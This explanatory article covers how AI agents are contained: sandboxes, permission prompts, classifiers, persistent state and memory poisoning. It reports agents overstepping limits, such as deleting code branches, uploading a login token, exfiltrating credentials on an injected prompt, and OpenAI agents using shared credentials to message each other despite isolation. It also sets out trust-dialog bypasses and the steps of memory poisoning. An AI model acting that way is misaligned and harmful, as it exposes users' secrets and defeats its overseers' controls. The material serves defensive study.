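# Containing AI agents: saved state, credentials and control of a computer

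## What does it mean to contain an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by calling tools in a loop. For example, it opens a file, runs a command, reads the result and picks its next step. Containing an agent means setting limits outside the model on which files it can open, which servers it can contact and which accounts it can use, so that the limits hold whatever the model outputs. Most of the methods come from ordinary computer security, where engineers have long confined untrusted programs to restricted processes, containers and virtual machines. The newer part is how much access people give to a program whose steps nobody specified in advance. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in its 2026 engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* that its agents now routinely have enough access to take down an internal service, a level of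 access it would have rejected out of hand a year earlier.

### How an agent works

One example is an agent that handles a company's expenses. It reads receipts from an inbox and posts each claim to an online finance service through an API, an interface meant for programs instead of people. To show that it is authorized, it sends an API key, a secret string, with every request. Security engineers call such secrets credentials, a term that also covers passwords and login cookies. Finally, the agent enters the totals in a desktop accounting program that has no API, so it has to read the screen and use the mouse and keyboard, as a clerk would.

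The language model in this agent only produces text. A second program, the harness, does the rest. It sends the model a context, which is all the text and images the model receives for its next step. The context contains instructions, the user's request, a list of tools and the results so far. The model then outputs a request for a tool, for example to open the newest message in the inbox. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model outputs no more requests. One complete run is a session. If the agent needs to run code, perhaps to convert a folder of scanned receipts, the harness can run it in a sandbox, which is a restricted process, container or virtual machine. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) lists the usual restrictions as a limited view of the filesystem, bounded network access, controlled environment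 variables, and no credentials unless somebody grants them explicitly.

Long sessions outgrow the context, so the harness must summarise or drop older material. To preserve the full record of events, the hosted service for long-running agents described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* keeps it in a log outside both the context and the sandbox, where a new harness can find it after a crash. The model's current context, the log and the sandbox's disk are therefore separate stores, and wiping one leaves the others intact.

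The context has no such separation. Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, compare it to the memory of a running program and note that the user's request and the files the agent reads share one buffer. A receipt from a stranger therefore sits next to the user's instructions. If the receipt contains a line asking for a copy of the whole inbox, the model may follow it as though the user had asked, which is called a prompt injection.

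### Containment and supervision

Anthropic's engineers describe two ways to limit the damage an agent can do. Under supervision, a person or a second model reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it. Containment restricts what the agent is able to do, without judging individual actions. For example, a supervisor of the expenses agent has to notice that an upload contains the inbox in order to stop it. A containment rule that lets the agent's code connect only to the finance service blocks the upload whether or not anyone notices what it contains.

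A supervisor's miss rate is never quite zero, whereas a boundary fails when someone has drawn it in the wrong place or built it badly. It then tends to fail every time. A boundary also limits what the agent can do, since an agent with no network connection can't file a claim. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the central difficulty as finding the tightest sandbox that still permits the task.

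Harm can start with the user, the model or an outside attacker. A user may be malicious, or may carelessly tell the agent to run a destructive command. The model may make a mistake or go beyond its task. An attacker may manipulate the agent through the files, web pages and tools it reads from, or attack the software around it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* separates the model's honest mistakes, such as taking a shared resource for a test copy, from overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes a step nobody authorised, such as using a credential it happened to find. The company's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. It isn't clear that better models reduce harm of this kind, because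 they make fewer obvious errors but Anthropic finds them better at reaching a goal by routes that nobody thought to forbid.

One boundary can protect against harm started by a user, the model or a poisoned document, because the harmful action is often the same in each case. For example, an agent might send a secret key outside the company because a user asked for it, because the model was trying to debug something, or because a document contained malicious instructions. A supervisor who judges by intent has to tell these cases apart, but keeping the key out of the sandbox prevents all three.

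An internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed that judging by intent can fail badly. A researcher phished an employee with an ordinary-looking request to run a prepared prompt. The prompt's setup steps told Claude to read the file holding the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, a classifier looking for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the files and on egress (where data may go from the sandbox) work in such a case, which seems right.

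A boundary protects only against harm that has to cross it. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they had been asked to do while staying inside the workspace they were allowed to use. OpenAI's agents also misused access they had been given, on a larger scale, in the July 2026 incident in which they attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to *Airlock* (2026), OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, but the agents used shared package-repository credentials, which they held legitimately, to leave messages for one another.

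### What the approval figures measure

The best-known numbers on supervision come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs on the developer's own computer. At launch it could read files freely but asked permission before changing a file, running a command or using the network. The company's telemetry showed users approved about 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an August post, gives the share as 97%.

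Most permission prompts concern harmless commands that even a perfectly attentive user would approve, so an approval rate doesn't measure carelessness. The experiment in the same August post is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor, gave them coding work in a test environment, and in each session replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than developers working on real projects. Anthropic also published the result to support a product change it was making that month.

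In an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants decided on each action, some relied on automated review, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Standing rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than case-by-case approval and 14.5 points less than automated review. Participants mostly set their rules to "ask" and then approved the actions when asked. By these estimates, case-by-case approval worked slightly better than automated review, the opposite of Anthropic's result, possibly because 18 prompts are too few for fatigue to set in.

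Even a user who reads prompts carefully may have too little information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the action was approved automatically. In 31, the prompt contained too little information. For example, a user who approves a command that runs a setup script authorises everything in the script, but the prompt shows only the script's name.

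Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that a sandbox built from operating system features cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. Prompts fell because commands inside the sandbox can run without the user's approval. The figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented.

The third figure is for auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. This classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't use them to influence its decision. It missed nine (about 17%) of 52 real overeager actions from Anthropic employees' sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With a sample of that size, the usual binomial formula gives a range of about 9% to 30% for the true rate. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic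 attempts to smuggle data out, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user said as consent to it.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested the same system from outside, on tasks that deliberately left the permitted scope unclear, and found a miss rate of 81%. They attribute the gap to the different workload and don't claim to refute the 17%. Part of the gap arises because auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without consulting the classifier, and 36.8% of the actions that changed anything were such edits. The classifier's miss rate on the actions it did check was still 70.3%.

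Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In the August experiment it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. That second result is weak evidence about the classifier, because the same models with no permission checks gave way only 0.09% of the time on average. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) has asked for more independent confirmation, which seems right because the approval rates, the 84% and the classifier's 17% and 89% all come from Anthropic's reports on its own product. Auto mode is spreading anyway, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic describes the classifier as one layer to use inside a sandbox,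 not as a substitute for the sandbox.

### Three isolation patterns

Anthropic's products use three kinds of boundary, and other companies' agents follow similar lines.

The simplest form of containment is a temporary server container. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a container on Anthropic's servers, with a filesystem that lasts only for the session. The code can't access the user's computer, so Claude can't do much for the user there. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar setup for agents in the style of OpenAI's Codex, with a separate cloud sandbox for each task.

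Claude Code needs the developer's files, so its sandbox runs on the user's machine. The operating system lets commands write inside the project folder and blocks their network access by default. Anthropic stresses that each limit depends on the other. A hijacked agent with network access could send out the developer's login keys, and one with unrestricted file access could alter the system to gain network access. The main weakness is that a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to enforce it for each command. A user tired of approval prompts can click through one and let a command run outside the sandbox.

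The third pattern is a local virtual machine, which Claude Cowork uses because its users are office workers who aren't expected to judge shell commands. The virtual machine has its own operating system, and the only user files it can access are those in a folder the user selected and a settings folder. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's keychain. Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure of the virtual machine then made the product unusable, so Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and kept code execution inside. Another drawback of the isolation is that corporate security software on the computer can't see inside the virtual machine.

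How much outside limits help in practice depends on the model. Niu and colleagues ran 406 attacks on always-on agents with lasting access to a user's files and credentials. A hardened platform cut the attacks' success rate against GPT-5.4 from 70% to 22%, partly by removing features that the attacks relied on. The rate against Claude Opus 4.6 was already near 22% on every platform, so hardening made almost no difference. Malicious plugins, which load straight into the agent's runtime, succeeded every time on platforms without hardening, regardless of the model.

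### What a sandbox leaves open

Now consider the expenses agent running in a sandbox on an employee's computer. The May 2026 version of *Sandboxing*, from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes a sandbox that by default covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Those commands can read nearly the whole computer unless someone restricts them. The documentation lists built-in file tools and connected tool servers as running directly on the host. A careful company can tighten most of these defaults. Suppose it does, and the sandbox has no bugs.

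The agent still needs to know next week which receipts it has already claimed and which cost codes the company prefers, so some record must outlive the session. An attacker could use a receipt to get a false note into that record, for instance that one supplier's invoices need no check. This is called memory poisoning. The sandbox would let the agent write the false note because writing notes is part of its job.

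The agent also needs the API key. If the key is in the sandbox, any code running there can read it, and an injected instruction only has to get the agent to read it. The company can keep the key outside the sandbox with a credential broker, a trusted component that adds the key to approved requests. Someone still has to decide which requests to approve, because a false claim goes to the same finance service as an honest one.

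The accounting program runs outside the sandbox, on the employee's desktop among their other windows and signed-in accounts, and the agent has to go there to type in the totals. According to the same Claude Code documentation, an agent that controls the screen works on the user's actual desktop, with a permission prompt as the barrier between it and each application.

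## What is left over when an agent's session ends?

The expenses agent's list of claimed receipts is one example of persistent state, which is anything that outlives a session and can affect a later one. Other examples are a saved note, a folder of files, a scheduled job and an expense claim that the finance service has already paid. Some of it is memory, which someone keeps so that the agent will read it again. The rest exists for other reasons, such as faster start-up or recovery after a crash.

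AAIF's *Agent memory*, an overview from an industry foundation for agent software, separates memory from checkpoints. A checkpoint lets an unfinished run resume, perhaps with an approval still pending, while memory is meant to influence future work. The two usually need different retention and access rules. The table lists what the expenses agent would typically leave behind.

| Kind of state | Example in the expenses agent | Where it lives | How long it lasts | Who can write to it | Does the next session load it automatically? |
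|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session log | Every receipt read, tool call and result | The provider's servers or the employee's disk | Weeks, or until someone deletes it | The harness, which copies in whatever the agent reads | Only when resuming the same session |
| Sandbox disk | Converted scans and helper scripts | A container or virtual machine | Usually until the session ends | The agent's code | No, if the sandbox is new |
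| Cached container | Scan-conversion software, already installed | The provider's servers | Hours or days | The setup script and the packages it installs | Yes, as the starting environment |
| Snapshot | A copy of the disk, sometimes with working memory | The provider's or company's storage | Until it expires or someone deletes it | Any program running before the copy | Yes, if the session starts from it |
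| Mounted workspace | The receipts folder | The employee's disk | Until someone deletes the files | The employee, the agent and anyone sharing the folder | The files are there, but the agent has to open them |
| Instruction and memory files | Cost codes, list of receipts already claimed | The project folder, home folder or a hosted store | Until someone edits or deletes them | The employee, colleagues and often the agent | Often, at least in part |
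| Project settings | Start-up commands, list of tool servers | The project folder | Until someone changes them | Anyone who can change the folder | Yes, the harness applies them |
| Scheduled job | "Process the inbox every Friday" | A scheduling service | Until someone cancels it | The employee, or the agent if it has a scheduling tool | It starts the next session |
| Effects on outside services | Filed claims, sent emails | Those services | Permanently, unless the service allows a reversal | The agent, through its accounts | No, but the agent sees them when it queries the service |

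The riskiest leftover state is anything that an outsider can write to and that the next session loads automatically. For example, an agent that processes receipts every week could save a line from one malicious receipt and load it again in every later session. Login cookies in a browser profile and saved permissions to control particular applications can also remain after a session ends.

### Session logs

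Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents, originally kept the log, the harness and the sandbox in one container, so the session was lost if the container failed. Anthropic then separated them, so a replacement harness can continue from the last event in the log. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can request a new sandbox and try again. The harness can also fetch any part of the log, such as the events just before a particular action, after it has dropped out of the model's context.

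A new session doesn't receive the old log by default, but the log still exists. As of October 2026, Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says it lasts until the customer deletes it.

Claude Code stores logs on the user's disk as plain text, protected only by the operating system's file permissions, and keeps them for 30 days by default. The logs include everything that passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output, so a password printed by a command can stay readable for a month. Since version 2.1.248 of Claude Code, logs of sessions started or last continued in Claude Desktop or Cowork have had no default age limit, except under some company configurations.

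When a long session resumes from a log, the harness may load a summary into the model's context instead of the full history. AAIF points out that a summary can keep a mistaken conclusion but omit the evidence behind it. The expenses agent might resume with "supplier already verified" in its context but without the email that led it to think so.

### Disks, caches and snapshots

The disk in claude.ai's code container lasts for one session. OpenAI's hosted sandboxes also give each session a separate workspace, where files stay between the user's messages. As of October 2026, OpenAI may delete a sandbox after an hour without activity or automatic keep-alive signals. The service publishes permanent copies of files that the agent saves in a designated output folder, so the customer can still download them after the sandbox is deleted. Other platforms let the operator keep the whole disk. Google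 Cloud's *Manage Agent Sandbox storage* describes how an operator can delete the sandbox at the end of a session but keep its disk for later use.

Coding agents often need software that takes minutes to install, so their providers cache an environment with it already installed. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes this process for Codex cloud, its hosted coding agent, which copies the project's code into a container, runs the customer's setup script and caches the result for up to 12 hours. For a later task, Codex starts from the cached container, switches to the branch the task needs and can run a short maintenance script to update the software. Codex removes secrets meant only for setup before the agent starts, but a setup script that copied one into a file could leave it in the cache.

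Claude Code's cloud service works similarly but keeps its cache for roughly seven days, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*. Each session gets a new virtual machine whose disk starts as a copy of the one saved after the setup script finished. Installed packages and files carry over, including the files of any database the script started, but the database itself does not keep running.

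Claude Code makes its cached copy before the agent starts work. Software that the agent installs during a session doesn't carry over to other sessions, so a hijacked agent can't simply leave a malicious program in the cache for next time. Malicious software is more likely to get into the cache through the setup script. If the script downloads a compromised package, every session that starts from the cache will have that package until the cache expires or someone forces a rebuild. Claude Code rebuilds the cache early if the customer changes the setup script or the list of allowed network hosts, and Codex does so if its scripts, environment variables or secrets change. Neither company lists the withdrawal of a bad package as a trigger.

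A snapshot of a running machine saves its working memory as well as its disk, so each program can resume exactly where it stopped. A program has to hold a secret in working memory to use it. Suppose the expenses agent's harness fetches the API key at start-up, sends it with each request and never writes it to a file. A copy of the disk would normally miss the key, but a snapshot would save it to storage along with everything else in memory, and anyone able to read the snapshot could search for it. Restoring the snapshot would also bring the key back, even if the company had since deleted it from its password store. To make the copied key useless, the company would have to revoke it at the finance service.

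Claude Code has a diagnostic command that saves the process's working memory to a file. Anthropic warns that the file contains the full conversation and any credentials the process held. Neither the 30-day clean-up nor the command for purging a project's data removes this file.

### Files that the next session reads

The folder that a user selects for Claude Cowork is on the user's own disk, so the agent's changes to it remain after the virtual machine shuts down. Anthropic offers three modes for the folder: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. For the expenses agent, a company could make the receipts read-only and give the agent a separate folder for its output. The software has to follow any shortcut inside the folder before checking whether access is allowed, since the shortcut may point to a file elsewhere on the disk.

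Some files matter more because the harness puts them into the model's context without waiting for the agent to open them. At the start of a local session, Claude Code loads instruction files named CLAUDE.md from the current folder and every folder above it. People normally write these files, though they can ask Claude to add to them. Claude also writes its own notes through a feature called auto memory, which in October 2026 is on by default for sessions on the user's machine. Claude decides what to save, and Anthropic describes four kinds of note, covering the user's preferences, corrections, current projects and where to find outside information. Every new session in the same project loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the notes' index, whichever comes first, and Claude opens individual notes when it needs them. The 30-day clean-up skips the notes, so they can outlast the conversations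 they came from.

Managed Agents sessions start without memory unless the customer attaches a memory store, which appears in the sandbox as a folder. The harness gives the model a description of the folder and its purpose, but the agent has to open the files to see what they contain. The store outlasts the sandbox, and Anthropic keeps earlier versions of each file for at least 30 days.

A disposable sandbox therefore doesn't make an agent stateless. A program is stateless if each run depends only on the current request. If the company deleted the expenses agent's sandbox every Friday, Monday's session would still load last month's notes and apply the project's settings. Claude Code's cloud sessions each get a new virtual machine. Personal instruction files stay on the user's own computer, but Anthropic lists the project's instructions, start-up commands and tool servers as available in every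 cloud session, because they are part of the code that the service copies in. An agent that can change the project can therefore change what later sessions start with, if somebody merges the change.

Some developers run agents in their own disposable containers and want to keep the state. Anthropic tells them to arrange storage for conversation logs separately from memory files and other files in the working folder. It's easy to save one and lose the others, and losing state can also cause harm. If the expenses agent loses its list of claimed receipts, it may file the same claims again, even though the finance service still has them. It may also file a claim twice if the sandbox crashes just after the service accepts it, because the log won't contain a success message.

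Scheduled jobs can start a session with nobody present. Claude Code's scheduled cloud runs, called routines, use the same environments and network limits as other cloud sessions. If someone archives the environment a routine depends on, the routine can't start new sessions there, but sessions already running continue.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Instruction files and settings files often sit in the same folder, but the model may not follow the instructions, while the harness applies the settings whatever the model outputs. In Claude Code, settings can include hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed points, such as the start of a session. They can also affect which tool servers start (separate programs that give the agent extra tools). These files come with a project's code, so a developer who downloads a stranger's project gets the stranger's settings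 too. Claude Code therefore asks whether the user trusts the folder before it begins work.

From July 2025, researchers reported several ways around that question. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three that researchers at the security company Check Point found. In the first, a hook ran after the user agreed to trust the folder, but the prompt didn't explain that agreeing would run it. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

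The second problem, which they reported in September, was more serious. A project's settings could approve the project's own tool servers, whose start-up commands then ran before the user had time to read the prompt. Anthropic fixed this within three weeks. In the third, a setting could redirect Claude Code's network traffic to another server. Claude Code sent requests containing the user's Anthropic API key before the user answered the prompt, so the key could go to an attacker. Anthropic fixed this in December by holding back network requests until the user agrees.

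Nizry, in *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, showed that other programs' configuration files could also make Claude Code run code before the prompt. An early fix closed one route but left a similar one open until version 2.0.71, in December 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) covers configuration files for a package manager. In March 2026, OSV's *Claude Code has a Workspace Trust Dialog Bypass via Repo-Controlled Settings File* (2026) described how a project's settings could make Claude Code skip the prompt. Version 2.1.53 fixed this.

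Anthropic says it fixed the cases in which code ran too early the same way, by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept the prompt before it reads or runs the project's configuration. It advises other developers to treat opening a project with the same suspicion as a request from the internet. The series of reports suggests that this rule is hard to apply completely, because every program the harness calls at start-up may have its own configuration files.

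After the fix, it is also unclear what the user has agreed to. In *TrustFall*, a report from the security vendor Adversa AI, Utevsky tested version 2.1.129 and found that a project could still start its own tool servers as soon as the user accepted the prompt to trust its folder. Those servers ran outside any sandbox, with the user's full privileges, and the prompt no longer mentioned them. Anthropic replied that trusting a folder means consenting to its whole configuration. Utevsky doesn't dispute that definition but argues, it seems rightly, that users can't give informed consent to something the prompt leaves out.

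The coding agents Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI also started project servers immediately after the user agreed. Gemini CLI at least listed the servers by name, which gives a careful user something to check. Claude Code shows no prompt in automated build systems, so protection there has to come from limits on the machine and its credentials.

### State shared between simultaneous sessions

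Sessions that run at the same time can affect each other before either ends. If the company runs two copies of the expenses agent to clear a backlog, both could read the list of claimed receipts, find that the same taxi receipt is missing from it, and file a claim for it.

Developers often give each coding session a separate working copy of the project so that the agents don't overwrite each other's files. But in Claude Code, all working copies of one repository on the same machine share one auto memory folder, according to Anthropic, so a mistaken note saved there during one session is available to the others.

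Customers can let Managed Agents share memory by attaching the same memory store to several sessions, each of which then receives the others' changes. Sessions have read and write access by default, but the customer can attach a store as read-only. According to Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, from April 2026, agents can work on one store without overwriting each other. A program that edits the store directly can also include a fingerprint of the version it last read, and the edit fails if the file has changed since. These checks prevent lost edits, but they can't detect false information in an agent's notes.

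Sharing also makes access rules harder to get right. AAIF describes tests that Margalit and colleagues ran on MemClaw, their own shared-memory service, while it was serving customers. The separation between customers held, but one method of direct lookup bypassed a narrower limit on what individual agents could read. The service could also reject a correction as a duplicate before running the step that replaces outdated memories. The tests cover only this service, so they don't show how common these faults are elsewhere.

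Besides memory, users can share containers, environment variables and files. In Codex cloud, all the Business or Enterprise users with access to an environment share one cached container, and resetting it affects everyone. Claude Code's shared cloud environments copy the same environment variables into every member's session, where any command can read them. In Anthropic's API, all the keys in a workspace give access to the same file storage. Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that someone with one developer's stolen key could therefore obtain the contents of files that colleagues had uploaded, and delete the files.

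Giving each session its own sandbox doesn't guarantee that the sessions are separate. In August 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the supposedly isolated OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack had exchanged files as well as messages.

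## How can text planted in one session steer a later one?

An attacker could put a false claim in a receipt, for example that one supplier's invoices need no check. The harm would be limited if the expenses agent followed the claim only once. But if the agent saves it to memory, the claim could mislead the agent in every later session that loads it, without the attacker sending anything more.

### The four steps of memory poisoning

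Memory poisoning takes four steps. The agent reads hostile content, the agent or its memory system saves some of it, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The attack fails if any step fails. The attacker only needs to put text in a document, email or web page that the agent will read, and doesn't need access to the memory.

In some products, the model decides what to keep and calls a memory tool to save it. In others, a separate program goes through the session afterwards and extracts whatever seems worth keeping. This program can save a hostile instruction that the agent ignored.

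Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark for this kind of attack, describe memory with two formulas. They number the sessions t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. After session t, the memory contains

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

and before session t, the agent receives

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- xₜ is the user's request in session t.
- τₜ (tau) is the full record of session t, including the request, the agent's actions, the results of those actions and the final answer.
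- Mₜ is everything in memory after session t. Memory starts empty, so M₀ contains nothing.
- U is the update, meaning whatever the memory system does to turn the old memory and the new record into the new memory. It may copy, summarise, merge or discard text.
- ρ (rho) is the retrieval method, which selects the parts of memory that seem relevant to the request.
- cₜ is the text that ρ selects. The harness puts it in the model's context together with the request.

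Suppose the expenses agent reads the hostile receipt in session 3. The receipt's text is now part of τ₃, so U can copy the false note about the supplier into M₃. In session 4 the employee asks the agent to process a new batch of receipts, which is x₄. If ρ selects the false note, the note becomes part of c₄. The model then receives it alongside the employee's genuine request and may skip the check.

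### A small chance repeated over many sessions

A simple calculation shows why saving the text matters so much. Let p be the probability that the agent saves the hostile text after reading it, and let q be the probability that any one later session retrieves the text and acts on it. If the text is in memory, the chance that none of the next n sessions acts on it is (1 − q)ⁿ. The chance of at least one activation is therefore

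p(1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

Suppose planted text has a 10% chance of entering memory (p = 0.1) and, once there, a 5% chance of activating in each later session (q = 0.05). The chance that stored text never activates in 50 sessions (n = 50) is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. The overall chance of at least one activation is therefore 0.1 × (1 − 0.077), or about 9%. With only one later session, it would be 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.5%. More sessions can't raise the chance above p, because the attack needs the text to be in memory.

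The formula assumes that the text stays in memory, that q is the same in every session, and that sessions are independent, meaning an activation in one doesn't change the chance of an activation in another. The last assumption can easily fail because people tend to repeat the same kinds of task. In an extreme case, 5% of users might trigger the saved text in every session and the other 95% never. The average value of q would still be 0.05, but the chance that a given reader of the page suffers at least one activation in 50 sessions would be only 0.5%. The average number of activations per reader would be 0.25 with or without independence, so in the extreme case fewer people would be harmed, but each would be harmed more.

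The value of q can also change over time. It may rise if the agent acts on the planted text and saves a record of doing so, because that record can look like evidence of an established practice. It may fall as retrieval returns other notes instead, or drop to zero if the user notices something odd and deletes the entry.

### Getting the text saved

*MemoryDojo* and two other studies from 2026 measured how often each step succeeds. In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues gave six models documents containing planted instructions meant to make the assistant store a made-up fact about its user. The attacker couldn't see the user's memory, change it directly or take part in later conversations.

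The researchers paired documents with 700 false memories. Of these, 500 were about the user's preferences or beliefs, and 200 were about actions the agent should take, such as where to send files. The researchers searched for one attack template they could reuse instead of writing a new attack for each pair. One model proposed versions of the template, and a second model examined the failures and suggested changes.

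The table shows results when the model controlled its own memory. The last column covers a later session with a related agent task and counts only cases where the false memory was already in the model's context.

| Model | Saved a false preference or belief | Saved a false instruction about actions | Acted on the false memory in a related agent task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 83% |
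| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 80% |

Saving rates were lower for every model when a separate program managed the memory, but for false instructions about actions they were still between 46.5% and 82.5% on every model except Claude. A cruder attack hid the planted text in a fake user review. It worked less than 5% of the time against the two GPT models but 79% of the time against DeepSeek when the goal was a false preference or belief.

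Claude Sonnet 4.6 often explicitly refused to save the planted text. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything in a set-up modelled on OpenAI's own product, but less in set-ups modelled on Claude or Gemini, which present documents and memory tools differently. The rates in the table therefore depend on the surrounding software as well as the model.

The researchers also took 25 attacks that had succeeded in the main experiment and tried them by hand on public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases and Kimi in 22. These results show that the live products were vulnerable, but the counts don't estimate the usual success rate because the researchers chose attacks that had worked before.

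*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, September 2026) tested two complete agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own devices to handle everyday tasks. Both agents ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max, so the Claude Code results don't show how Anthropic's own models would behave in it.

In each trial, a user gave the agent a document and asked it to answer a quiz question. The document also contained a planted rule for a later task, for example to add an outsider to new calendar events. The researchers built 360 such documents from 30 questions, four kinds of rule and three formats. The agents saved the rule in 73.7% of trials on OpenClaw and 66.9% on Claude Code. With every model, the agents still answered at least 80% of the quiz questions correctly, so a user would have little reason to suspect the document.

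The format of the rules strongly affected how often the agents saved them. OpenClaw saved 99.4% of the rules in plain text, 67.2% of those in PDFs and 54.5% of those in images. The figures for Claude Code were 91.4%, 61.9% and 47.5%. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because plain text enters the task directly, whereas the agent has to open a PDF or an image with a tool, which makes it more likely to treat the content as untrusted. If that is right, the average rates may overstate how often agents save hostile text when they mostly find it through their tools.

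On Claude Code, planted text also succeeded more often when written as if the user were speaking (83.0%) than when it gave the same rule in an impersonal style (48.1%). The shared context makes this impersonation possible.

### Retrieving the text and acting on it

A false memory's effect depends heavily on what the user asks for next. In the *Hidden in Memory* experiment, a separate model chose which memories to load. It retrieved the false memory 94–98% of the time for related agent tasks, but only 13–18% of the time for unrelated ones. When the false memory was loaded for an unrelated task, the models acted on it in 6–17% of cases.

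The paper's abstract gives a range of 60–89% for how often models acted as the attacker intended, as in the last column of the table. This range covers only cases where the earlier steps succeeded and the user asked for a related task. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, multiplying the rates for saving (6.5%), retrieval (94%) and action (60%) gives about 4%. Pulipaka and colleagues also estimate success across all the steps. For related requests, their estimates are 41.0–73.9% for false preferences and beliefs and 3.0–66.0% for agent actions, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, neither kind exceeded 5%.

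Huang and colleagues report that, in a new session, agents followed the planted rule and leaked private information in 55.5% of trials on OpenClaw and 81.7% on Claude Code. These rates appear to assume that the rule is already in memory. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, Claude Code saved the rule in 69.7% of trials but followed it later in 92.5%, which couldn't happen if the second figure included the failed attempts to save it. Each later task also matched the rule exactly. For example, agents with a calendar rule were asked to create a calendar event. Multiplying the average rate of saving the rule by the average rate of following it later gives an overall success rate of roughly 41% for OpenClaw and 55% for Claude Code, for a user who reads the document and later requests the matching task.

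Checking an agent only in the session where it reads a planted document can miss an attack that takes effect later. Claude Code running on Qwen3-Max leaked information in only 6.4% of the sessions in which it read the document, but in 70.0% of the later tests.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary use weakens a planted rule. They ran the agents on DeepSeek-V4-Flash and gave them up to five harmless question-answering tasks before the matching request. The paper reports no consistent decline, but after five tasks the rule's success rate was below its starting point in all eight combinations of agent and task. Most drops were ten percentage points or less and could be chance, but the rate fell from 86.7% to 50.0% on Claude Code's form-filling task and from 36.7% to 10.0% on OpenClaw's email task. Ordinary use seems to weaken some planted rules but doesn't reliably remove them.

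### How the memory system changes the outcome

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues tested different memory systems against similar attacks. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and team-messaging tasks, each lasting 3 to 60 sessions. In each sequence, they added hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and did not interfere again. The attacker's goals were easy to check, such as sending a particular email or transferring $10 to a given account.

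The next table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna on sequences where all the tasks came from one field, such as banking. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary planted text, and the second is for text that another model rewrote over several practice rounds to suit the particular memory system. A run is one complete sequence of sessions, and later tasks are those after the session with the planted text.

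| Memory system | What it mainly stores | Runs where the planted text got into memory | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% / 97.9% | 89.8% / 93.4% | 21.0% / 44.0% | 45.7% / 71.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4% / 100% | 33.4% / 30.6% | 7.8% / 9.3% | 24.7% / 30.1% |
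| Letta | Several layers, one of which the agent always sees | 98.9% / 95.7% | 64.9% / 72.2% | 15.3% / 46.3% | 16.7% / 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Short facts taken from sessions | 60.8% / 77.4% | 56.7% / 71.7% | 7.9% / 21.0% | 14.5% / 39.8% |
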